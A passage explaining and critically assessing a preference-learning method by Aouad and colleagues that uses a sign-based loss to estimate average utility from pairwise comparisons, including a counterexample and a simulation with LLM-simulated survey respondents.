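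The zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere, so in practice Aouad and colleagues smooth it with a logistic curve that they make steeper during training. This is the sigmoid loss with a growing scale, so it tolerates flips in the same way, but it learns more slowly. For linear utilities, they prove that the error in the direction of the weights shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons rather than the usual four.

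Without symmetry, the method can fail. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer B to A by 4. Average utility favours B by 0.5, but A wins 52% of labels. Aouad and colleagues use an example of this type to show that minimising the logistic loss selects the wrong response. Minimising the zero-one loss selects the same response, because it also favours the one that wins most labels.

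Their experiment used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and the researchers fitted a linear utility to each person. With 200,000 training comparisons, the weights learned with the logistic loss were 63 degrees from the true average, compared with 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also reduced the share of pairs ordered differently from the average utility from about 13% to under 8%.

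The improvement is substantial, especially since the simulation did not impose symmetry on the population. But differences in taste may not explain all of it. Two simulated people's probabilities of preferring a given response differed by only about 10 percentage points on average, which seems too little to turn the logistic estimate by 63 degrees. Each model also had to learn 2,880 weights, so some of the error probably comes from limited data, which the two losses may handle differently. The sign estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between people, which supports differences in taste as an explanation for at least part of the improvement.
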